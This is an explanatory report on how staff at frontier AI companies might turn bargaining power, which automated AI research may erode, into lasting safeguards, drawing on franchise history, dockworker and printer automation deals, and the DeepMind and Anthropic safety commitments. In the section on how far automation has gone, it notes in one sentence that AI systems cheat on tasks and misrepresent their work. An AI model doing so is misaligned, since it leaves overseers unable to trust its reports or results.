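# How AI Company Staff Could Turn Temporary Bargaining Power into Lasting Safeguards

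## Why AI staff have bargaining power now and why it may fade

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their researchers and engineers have leverage because they can seriously harm their employers by leaving, refusing work, organising or speaking out. Staff have already used this leverage to oppose military contracts and ask for better whistleblower protection.

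AI companies are trying to build AI systems that can do AI research without their staff. A company that succeeds will need far fewer of its present staff, and possibly none. A concession that staff win today may then count for little unless it still constrains the company after staff lose the power to insist on it. A durable safeguard is a rule, right or body that does this. How good a safeguard staff can get depends on how strong their position is now and how long they have to use it.

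### Where the leverage comes from

Very few people can build frontier AI models. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025, a venture capitalist with more than a decade of AI investments relayed an unnamed technologist's guess that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The investor thought the number had already grown. Supply still responds slowly to demand, because the work often requires doctoral-level training, which takes years, and experience with clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of researchers at frontier companies in the thousands. It adds that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many of them, which gives a rough indication of their leverage.

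Pay gives some idea of how much employers value scarce staff. Brookings put packages for standout researchers at $5 million or more a year. By May 2026, the journalist Garrison Lovely was writing about billion-dollar packages in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. Both figures are for stars, not typical engineers. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it listed failure to retain key staff among the risks to investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. However, the risk factors ran to 93 pages, so one entry is weak evidence on its own.

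Staff also know things that outsiders cannot find out. The companies use models internally that the public has never seen, and they guard their methods closely. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that assesses AI risk, had access to internal data and interviewed researchers for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the company's speed would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. Engineers who could resign tomorrow know much of that roadmap. They could also describe a danger to a regulator or a reporter without needing a rare skill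 or the support of colleagues.

AI company staff can take their skill and knowledge elsewhere, and they can leave in groups. A group that quit OpenAI founded Anthropic, and others later left to found Safe Superintelligence. Brookings traces this practice back to 1957, when eight employees left Shockley Semiconductor to start Fairchild. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, staff secured his return by threatening to leave en masse. An employee acting alone has much less power. Perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model, because the company's leaders control training budgets of hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

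### How automated research would remove it

A threat to leave works because the employer cannot quickly replace the person leaving. Meanwhile, its next model is delayed, and a rival may gain the skills it lost. If an AI system could do the job equally well, the employer could replace the leaver as soon as it started another copy. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, with running costs like today's, a single frontier developer's computing power could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. A walkout by all of the developer's human researchers would then barely reduce its research capacity.

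Leaving for a rival would become a weaker threat for the same reason, since the rival would be running copies too. Inside knowledge should remain a source of power for longer, because people who are no longer needed can still report what goes on if they remain employed and have access to the company's systems. But this power would fade too, because, as Chan and colleagues warn, people who take less part in the research may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems.

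Several frictions could slow the process down. Extra research may bring diminishing returns, long training runs take months whoever supervises them, and experiments need computing power, which is limited. Most of these frictions would do little to preserve the staff's bargaining power. If experiments are waiting for chips, for example, an additional human researcher is worth less too. Staff would keep their bargaining power if there were important tasks that AI could not do, but Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be or how much they would slow progress.

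### How far it has gone

Anthropic publishes the most detail. Its R&D Automation Index grades the company's AI research on a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic says its model, Claude, "leads" work at this level. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the collaborating level or above, and none had reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's main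 internal platform.

Automation has gone further in coding than in research. AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. OpenAI and Google are less specific about their own use. OpenAI reports AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google reports it in almost all work that involves writing code.

All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records that outsiders cannot inspect, and it published the result weeks before filing to sell shares.

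Share of code is also a poor proxy for share of research. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so this cannot mean eight times the research. Kwa still concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions and provided that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is a big one, because it has become easy to produce code that nobody needs.

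Making researchers more productive also doesn't speed up a company's overall progress by the same amount. Anthropic at one point argued that its staff's productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger to double overall progress, which meant staff working roughly 40 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that about five times faster would be enough. If the lower number is right, the company's own survey figures already implied a dramatic speedup in overall progress.

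Through the summer, including in its August risk report, Anthropic maintained that AI had not doubled its pace of development, which is a threshold in its safety policy. An 11-week assessment by METR has cast doubt on that. METR's main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Its best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, which also gives METR's wider range for the true speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible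 that the July models had already crossed the threshold when Anthropic was denying it.

Anthropic then changed its position too. On 10 November it amended its prospectus to state that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with a document from the day before, in which the company judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. But any argument that uses the August finding to show that staff have plenty of time now relies on a position the company has given up.

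Even so, AI companies still need their staff. METR found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from them using AI as an assistant. McCandlish, summarising METR's conclusions, wrote that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AI systems also cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship, fails some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

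The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this rule, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. For example, if AI does four-fifths of the work ten times faster, the whole process runs about 3.6 times faster, and the remaining fifth, done by humans, takes up roughly 71% of the elapsed time. Even infinitely fast AI on those four-fifths could not make the process more than five times faster. If the people doing the remaining fifth stopped working, they would hold up the whole process.

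### Near the peak, or still climbing

Writing in the week that news broke of a union vote at Google DeepMind in Britain, Lovely argues that researchers at leading AI companies are for now irreplaceable in the most economically significant process in the world. Where legislation is absent, he writes, their labour power is one of the main constraints on the industry. But their work is meant to make them obsolete. Once AI can fully automate AI research, he argues, companies will be able to replace their most expensive workers with computer chips, and those workers will lose their leverage before the rest of society loses its own. He concludes that they should decide how to use that leverage while they have it.

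He thinks staff have a good deal of influence over whether their company signs a particular Pentagon contract, but he does not expect them to turn their employers away from automating research, because that is what the employers want most. Anthropic's share filing supports his view. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as putting "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, at the core of the business plan, with a claim by Anthropic that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Staff who asked Anthropic to stop would be asking it to give up its strategy. They would have better odds if they asked for rules about how it proceeds.

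The Brookings commentary, published a year earlier, predicted instead that the builders' power would only grow as the technology became more powerful. Amdahl's law gives that prediction some support, as does one of Anthropic's June 2026 scenarios, in which efficiency gains continue and humans keep control of direction. According to The Decoder's summary, companies of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and Anthropic sees itself on this path. Losing any one of those 100 people would harm the company far more than losing an employee does today.

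The two predictions mostly describe different stages of the same process. A person who does the last unautomated task becomes more valuable until AI can do it, and then their value falls sharply. This doesn't help the majority, whose tasks are automated earlier. A company that depends on 100 people can also afford to pay each of them enormously and select them for loyalty, so a smaller and more valuable workforce need not be more assertive. For most staff, Lovely's advice seems right even if his timing turns out to be early.

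The timing is uncertain. When Lovely wrote, people in the industry were talking about full automation within the year, though he thought it would take longer. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI handles months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic. Companies may miss their targets and trends may not continue, but staff who count on five more years of leverage are making a risky bet.

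### What weakens it already

Staff can lose a dispute long before AI can replace them, because their company can replace them with other people. Researchers have resigned after finding that they could not change their company's direction, and Brookings observes that others take their place, often with similar ideas. Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. Another company can also take on work that staff oppose. When Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after its staff opposed it, Palantir took it over. Open letters from Google and OpenAI employees in 2026 failed to stop the latest military deals.

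Equity, meaning company shares given as part of pay, is a less visible deterrent to pressing for safety. An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if she and her colleagues delayed a major release and the valuation fell by a tenth. If she resigned alone, the valuation would barely change, but she would give up any shares she had not yet earned. Acting would cost her money either way, while everyone would benefit from a safer model, including colleagues who kept quiet.

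DeepMind shows how an employer can use this. In 2017 its founders tried to break away from Google, which had bought the company three years earlier, because they worried about what Google would do with their inventions. Google raised salaries and stock awards for the founders and their staff, and they stayed, as Lovely recounts from reporting in the *New York Times*. The money very likely played a part, though the sequence of events does not prove that it was decisive.

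Brookings argues that staff have less reason than their leaders to maximise the share price at all costs, but concedes that workers at AI companies are also owners to varying degrees. Anthropic's plan to list its shares makes its staff more like owners. A listing could also let some of them quit, since people who can sell their shares can afford to leave. Shares may carry votes too. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body the company set up to hold it to its mission. That gives employees a say through ownership, but they can use it only alongside the founders.

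Staff also disagree about whether to use their power. Some fear that doing so would slow their own company and let a competitor get ahead. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His departure added to a public argument about slowing down, and within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were urging a slower pace. But his resignation does not show that staff agree on what to demand.

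Well-informed people disagree about how long staff will keep their bargaining power. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An engineer who expects to be indispensable for another decade has little reason to confront the company now, but a joint threat needs that engineer's support too.

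### What staff could ask for

A promise that a company makes under pressure is easy to break once the pressure ends, so the form of a concession matters as much as its content. Staff could seek several kinds:

- The company could bind itself to process commitments, which are set steps such as tests, reviews or pauses before it trains or releases a model.
- It could give up non-disparagement agreements, the contracts in which current or former employees promise not to criticise it.
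- A union could negotiate a collective agreement that lets workers refuse certain projects or gives them a say in how the company uses its models.
- Employees could elect some members of the board, a right that some countries grant by law under the name of codetermination.
- California could widen SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which protects some employees from retaliation when they report catastrophic risks.
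- Congress could pass the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would give AI workers protection under federal law.
- The company or an outside body could run an anonymous reporting channel, so that people can raise a concern without revealing who they are.

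## Why promises made under pressure lapse, and how earlier workers dealt with it

A promise is not credible if whoever makes it can break it with little consequence once the pressure ends. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson analyzed this commitment problem for the right to vote, a much bigger concession than anything AI staff are likely to ask for.

### Why elites gave away the vote

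In the nineteenth century, European elites gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. Britain widened its franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites did this because they feared revolution. But fear alone doesn't explain why they gave up power, because they could have kept it and paid the poor to stay calm, which would have been cheaper.

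Their model has two players, a rich elite and a poor majority. The poor can overthrow the elite in any period, but a revolution destroys some or all of the country's wealth. Each period is a crisis with probability q. In a crisis, enough wealth would survive to make revolution worthwhile. In a quiet period none would, so the poor don't revolt. The elite see which kind of period it is, then either extend the vote or keep power and choose how much to redistribute. The poor then decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote, they set the taxes from then on, and the elite cannot take the vote back.

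An elite that keeps power has no reason to pay anything in a quiet period. The most it can credibly offer is money during crises. Let T be what a poor person gains from one period of maximum redistribution, and let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that people give to the next period compared with this one. For a poor person deciding in a crisis, the elite's best offer is then worth less than the vote by

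β(1 − q)T / (1 − β).

1 − q is the chance that any later period is quiet and the money stops. For example, if β is 0.9, the redistribution that comes with the vote is worth 10T. The elite's best offer is worth only 1.9T if crises come in one period out of ten, and the poor may well prefer a revolution, but if crises come in nine out of ten, the offer is worth 9.1T and they may accept it.

So a group that is often dangerous can rely on favours, because it will soon be able to demand the next one, but a group that is rarely dangerous needs an institution. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state without a real extension of voting rights, while Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended the vote. AI staff could have even less recurring power than the British poor. If automated research makes them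 replaceable for good, their chance of being dangerous again (q) falls to zero, and favours that depend on their power will stop.

The British record fits the theory fairly well. After two decades of riots, Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1831 reform bill, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to widen the vote further, but the House of Commons was largely hostile because it saw no need. It changed its mind in 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park. Other explanations are that the elite's values may have changed, its factions may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have driven reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but they think the threat of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to poorer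 people. The timing in Britain supports their view but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that nobody can take the vote back is less safe. They argue that excluding people becomes difficult once political parties have formed. Yet by their own account, France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849 and took the vote away from 2.8 million men the following year. Their *Theory of Political Transitions* also cites Latin American coups aimed specifically at reducing redistribution. Institutions, even bad ones, do tend to persist, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explains in its background paper on their Nobel-winning work. But they persist because they are hard to remove, and how hard varies from case to case.

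The model also treats the poor as one player, so it leaves out the problem of getting them to act together, which is serious for AI staff. Its exact threshold between favours and votes is best read with some caution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the paper, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on that correction, treats the extension of the vote as a matter of degree. The basic point about credibility doesn't depend on where the threshold lies.

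### What a promise costs to break

The same reasoning applies to a company and its staff. Suppose a safeguard costs the company 10 a year for ten years, and staff are indispensable for the first two. These numbers are illustrative and ignore discounting. After two years, the company still has 80 to pay, so it will drop the safeguard if dropping it costs less than 80.

| What staff win | Cost of removing it | What the company does after year two | Years of protection | Total cost to the company |
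|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare promise | 0 | Drops it | 2 | 20 |
| A weakly protected rule | 50 | Pays 50 to remove it and saves 80 | 2 | 70 |
| A strongly protected rule | 90 | Keeps it | 10 | 100 |

The outcome also depends on how much damage staff could do by walking out. If it is 60, a company that looks ahead will make the bare promise, by which it loses only 20, and refuse both rules. If it is 75, staff could get the weakly protected rule, but this would waste their extra leverage, because the safeguard would still last only two years. To get all ten years, they need to threaten more than 100 in damage. The company loses more from a durable safeguard than from a promise, so staff have to ask for the safeguard while their position is strong, before they have only enough leverage to get a promise.

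The example leaves out several factors. Companies discount future costs, which makes the remaining 80 smaller and lets a weaker rule survive. Costs can also change. If competition raised the cost of the safeguard to 12 a year from the third year, the company would have 96 left to pay and would remove even the strongly protected rule. Nobody knows in advance when staff will stop being indispensable. Some executives also believe in the safeguards they agree to and may keep a promise even when breaking it would be profitable.

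Besides keeping or removing a rule, a company could leave it on paper and stop following it, or narrow it a little each year. The company may face almost no consequences for either if nobody outside notices.

The example's biggest omission is where the cost of removal, 50 or 90, comes from. It treats that cost as a fixed number, but most of the difficulty is in finding somebody to impose it. Staff can't, because they have lost their leverage by the time of removal, so it has to be somebody else, such as a court or a regulator.

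### The dockworkers' deal of 1960

Workers have faced this problem before. *Working Class New York* (Freeman, 2021) recounts that when the Second World War ended, the city's elevator operators could bring it to a halt by staying at home. Passengers then learned to press the buttons themselves, and the number of operators fell from more than 24,000 in 1950 to about 11,000 in 1970. Their union had some success winning termination pay, pensions and retraining, but it couldn't stop the job losses.

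Dockworkers on the US West Coast had more to trade. Their work rules limited how much cargo went into each sling, fixed the size of work gangs and required men to handle some cargo more than once. These rules made mechanisation much less profitable for employers. But their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), was isolated from the rest of the labour movement. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that Harry Bridges and the union's other leaders realised they could not resist the machines indefinitely, so they decided to give up the rules in exchange for payment while employers were still willing to pay.

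The terms are in the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) of the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers. Employers gained the right to change working methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring men they didn't need. In return they paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. Part of the fund guaranteed registered dockworkers and clerks a minimum number of paid hours if mechanisation reduced their work, but not if a fall in trade did. The rest paid for other benefits, including pensions for men who had to retire early.

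According to FoundSF, the agreement saved shippers and the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, roughly seven times the size of the fund. The union may have settled for too little, though neither side could have known how large the savings would be when they signed.

The union and employers ran the fund as joint trustees, and an outsider, the Coast Arbitrator, settled disputes they couldn't. The union also accepted limits on stopping work, the power that had won it the deal. Men had to keep working as directed during a dispute, and if they stopped in breach of the agreement, employers could cut their payments to the fund by up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of the annual contribution. Men could still stop work over genuine health and safety issues, but the union pledged that safety would "not be used as a gimmick". If AI staff ever win a right to stop work on safety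 grounds, their employers will probably want the same assurance.

The guarantee had clear limits from the start. It covered only men who were fully registered at the time, so anyone who joined later had no claim. If the money ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion. The whole agreement lasted only until 1 July 1966.

Even so, dockworkers were still in a strong position decades later. The Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck* (2002) reports that containers eliminated thousands of union jobs, but the remaining jobs stayed in the union and wages rose dramatically. In 2008 the ILWU let employers start automating whole terminals, again in return for benefits, and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers, says the arbitrator has upheld that right. The association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025) describes a plan that still guarantees a weekly income to eligible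 registered workers who can't get full-time work, including those who lose it to technology. The plan does exist, though the employers have an interest in making their contract look generous.

This is a weaker precedent for AI staff than it looks. The 1960 agreement lasted less than six years. Dockworkers have a guarantee today because employers still needed people to move the containers, so the union could keep bargaining. AI staff face a situation the dockworkers never did, in which the employer no longer needs them at all.

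### The printers' deal of 1974

Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, which represented New York's newspaper printers, had extraordinary control over the rooms where its members set type. Even the foremen belonged to the union, and a printer with a steady job could hire his own substitute whenever he liked. In December 1962 the local began a 16-week strike that shut down four papers and led four others to lock out their workers, according to the Los Angeles Times obituary of its leader, *Bertram A. Powers, 84; led strike against eight New York papers*. In 1965 it won a veto over automation machinery, TIME reported later that year.

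Freeman observes that when the bargaining power of New York's workers peaked in the late 1960s, most of them saw no need for new institutions to protect their livelihoods. Jobs were plentiful, and experts said that automation would not reduce the demand for labour. The workers who did worry were mostly those already close to a crisis. Well-paid engineers who expect to be indispensable for years may likewise see no need for protection while they still have the power to secure it.

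The printers' crisis came in the 1970s, when computers began to set type. In May 1974 the printers struck the *Daily News* and found that it could print two million papers a day without them, as History of Information recounts. Helen Zalph, a printer there, remembered members of other unions crossing the picket line and doing some of the printers' work. In her 1981 interview, History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, she called the contract that followed "kind of a miracle".

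That contract let the *Times* and the *Daily News* automate fully. In return, 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times*, effectively got jobs for life, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The contract was to run for eleven years, or ten according to the obituary, but Zalph explained that the job guarantee would outlast it. Members approved the deal 1,009 to 41, TIME's *New York Goes Modern* reported.

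The most likely reason publishers paid so much to printers whose strike had just failed to stop a newspaper is that the printers had a veto over automation. They had won it when they could still shut the papers down, and in 1974 the publishers still wanted the union's consent to automate. If so, a right won at the height of the union's power kept some of its value after the union had lost most of its power to disrupt. The union then exchanged that right for a guarantee to individual printers.

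The papers quickly used their new freedom. The *Times* set its last issue on Linotype machines, which cast type from hot metal, in July 1978. By 1981 the *Daily News* had half as many printers as before, and Zalph thought they were doing almost double the work. Local 6's membership fell drastically, and the local merged into the Communications Workers of America in 1987, according to NYU Libraries' *Bertram Powers Papers and Photographs*.

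The printers had also kept exclusive rights to some work, but these weakened much faster than the job guarantee. Zalph said that in the old composing room, anyone else who touched a piece of metal type was chased off the floor. Once reporters had their own terminals, they could correct a story on screen, which was printers' work, without a printer seeing. The rule still existed, but the union could not tell when someone broke it.

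Printers elsewhere had similar job guarantees, and their experience shows how employers tried to get out of them:

- One newspaper dismissed its guaranteed printers after a partial reorganisation and merger. In a 1981 decision carried by Leagle, a federal appeals court overruled a lower court that had declined to give the guarantee full effect.
- The *Chicago Sun-Times* had guaranteed 96 printers their wage rate until they retired, resigned or died, but it had kept the right to transfer them. It told them that it would move 15 of them to door-to-door sales. The printers fought the plan as age discrimination and won a ruling, according to the CWA's *Chicago Sun-Times Printers Win Age Bias Ruling*.
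- In 2009 the New York Times Company demanded $20 million in concessions from unions at the *Boston Globe*, including an end to lifetime job guarantees that were more than 16 years old, as Poynter (2009) reported.

The *Daily News* itself went bankrupt. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a case between the paper and Local 6, *In re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992), nearly twenty years after the union had accepted automation. The judges wrote that they didn't know whether the paper would survive. American bankruptcy law lets a court release an insolvent employer from a union contract under certain conditions, so even a lifetime guarantee depends on the employer's finances.

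On the whole, the guarantee held up better than a promise would have. Employers spent decades trying to buy it back, reinterpret it or escape it because they could not ignore it.

### Where the comparison fails

AI staff who ask for safeguards would have a harder task than dockworkers and printers, who were protecting their own jobs and income, because the staff would mostly be protecting other people.

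A dockworker knows when he is underpaid and has good reason to complain, and a printer who loses a guaranteed job can sue under the contract. People outside an AI company may never find out that it skipped a safety test, and even if they do, they have no contract with the company. The engineers who negotiated the test could complain on their behalf, but those who have left the company may lack the evidence, the legal right or the motivation.

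The printers' guarantee also became cheaper every year as members retired, and it was no longer needed once the last of them had gone. A safety rule, by contrast, may become more expensive as competition increases, and the public will need it most after the staff who won it have left.

Employers also wanted the two unions' permission to mechanise, and they could pay for it out of the savings. AI staff have no comparable veto, and many are already helping to automate their own work. A rule that delays a model takes something away from the company without giving it anything as obviously valuable in return. The company might prefer to offer shares or generous severance, and staff might accept. The dockworkers and printers made a similar trade, giving up control over the work for money and security. That was reasonable because they were the people at risk, but the same trade by AI staff would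 make them comfortable without making anyone else safer.

### Four tests of durability

The theory and the two bargains suggest four questions to ask of any safeguard that AI staff might win.

**Who can revoke it?** If the company's own leaders can withdraw a safeguard whenever they like, it is only a promise, however formal the document. It is stronger if they need the agreement of somebody who wants to keep it. It also matters who can reinterpret the safeguard. The *Sun-Times* didn't have to revoke its guarantee to tell printers they would be selling door to door.

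**Who besides staff can enforce the promise?** Printers could go to court, and dockworkers had an arbitrator whose authority didn't depend on their winning the next strike. But courts and arbitrators generally wait for somebody to bring a case, so an AI safeguard needs an outsider with both the legal right to bring one and a reason to do so.

**Does the safeguard still work with few employees left?** Some safeguards need many employees because they can only be enforced by a walkout. Others work even for one person, as the job guarantee did for each printer who held it. If automation shrinks the workforce, the first kind could fail without anyone breaking a rule.

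**Does it bring information to someone able to act?** Zalph's union had a right to the work but couldn't see who was doing it. AI companies are harder to see into than a composing room. A regulator that can impose large fines can do little about a danger nobody reports to it, and an employee achieves little by reporting the danger to a manager with no power to stop the work.

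## Company safety commitments, from DeepMind's ethics board to Anthropic's pause pledge

AI staff can seek a safeguard most easily from their own company, because its leaders can adopt a process commitment without waiting for a legislature or a union vote. But leaders can usually drop such a commitment just as easily, and two of the industry's best-known safety commitments have lapsed. DeepMind's founders obtained one by contract when they sold their company to Google in 2014. Anthropic made the other voluntarily in 2023, when it pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

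### DeepMind's terms of sale

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in January 2014 for more than $500 million, after Facebook had also bid. Lovely, drawing on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, writes that Facebook's offer would have paid the founders twice as much, but Mark Zuckerberg refused to put DeepMind's technology under an independent ethics board. Google agreed that no military would ever use the technology. It also agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind might build, meaning roughly AI that can do most of what people can. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati 2014) reported the board's creation the same month.

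Few AI employees will ever bargain from as strong a position as DeepMind's founders did. Two of the world's richest companies wanted to buy DeepMind, and the founders gave up a great deal of money for these terms. But after the sale, they worked for the company whose promises they needed to enforce.

The ethics board met in 2015 and, by Lovely's account, never again. Its members included Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, but also Google co-founder Larry Page, so it was not very independent. DeepMind would not name the members or confirm that they had met, so outsiders could not tell that the board had stopped meeting. The Guardian asked repeatedly and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the board was "progressing very well". He also called it "an internal board".

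The founders then tried to loosen Google's control. Their attempt to break away in 2017 ended with Google raising their pay. In later talks, DeepMind's leaders proposed a partial spin-out or a legal structure used by non-profits, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021). Neither made financial sense for Google, which had paid for the company and was still covering its losses. Google's parent, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021 and left the review of DeepMind's work to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

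The ban on military use seemed to hold for longer. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and technology likely to cause overall harm. That year, DeepMind and its founders signed an open letter against letting machines decide to kill people. But in April 2024, *Time* reported that Google was providing cloud computing to Israel's military. In early 2025, Hassabis and another Google executive announced a new version of the principles without the section on prohibited uses. When asked whether this was a compromise to keep pursuing AGI, Hassabis said no. He pointed to geopolitical uncertainty and said nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted.

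In 2026 Google agreed to provide its AI to the Pentagon for "any lawful use" in classified work. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* contrasts this deal with the condition on which Hassabis sold DeepMind, and reports that a researcher resigned after trying to prevent the deal.

Google wrote its AI principles itself, as a concession to staff, so it could change them without anyone else's agreement. The section on prohibited uses lasted less than seven years. DeepMind's sale contract should have been harder to escape, but the parties to a contract can normally change it whenever they agree, and the founders had become Google's employees. Later staff and the public were not parties, so they probably had no right to sue. The founders might have had that right, but there is no public sign that they used it, and they would have struggled to show what they lost when the ethics board failed to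 meet. Google paid more to keep DeepMind's people in 2017 and has since lost some goodwill, but it kept the company and its technology.

Google also merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. A promise about "DeepMind's technology" is harder to apply when that technology is used in most of Google's products.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, a model that reaches a certain capability level needs matching safeguards, which the company calls an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

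Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last before the change. Its introduction describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company has measures in place that keep the risks acceptable. The policy later turns this commitment into a working rule about ASL-3 security, which is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If a model still in training proved as capable as one that needed this protection, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

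A footnote weakened the pledge. If a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", as long as it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says this exception had grown. The 2023 policy allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

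Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress or have a comparable effect in another key field:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. It "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
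- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.

Neither promise applies if Anthropic has a close rival that is careless. The company also set out stricter standards that it thinks the whole industry should meet, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Anthropic's reasons

In a post accompanying the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped.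 Third, one company might be unable to meet the stricter levels alone. A report from RAND, a research institute, had described its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic argued that defining those levels loosely enough to meet them easily would defeat their purpose. Its central argument was that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

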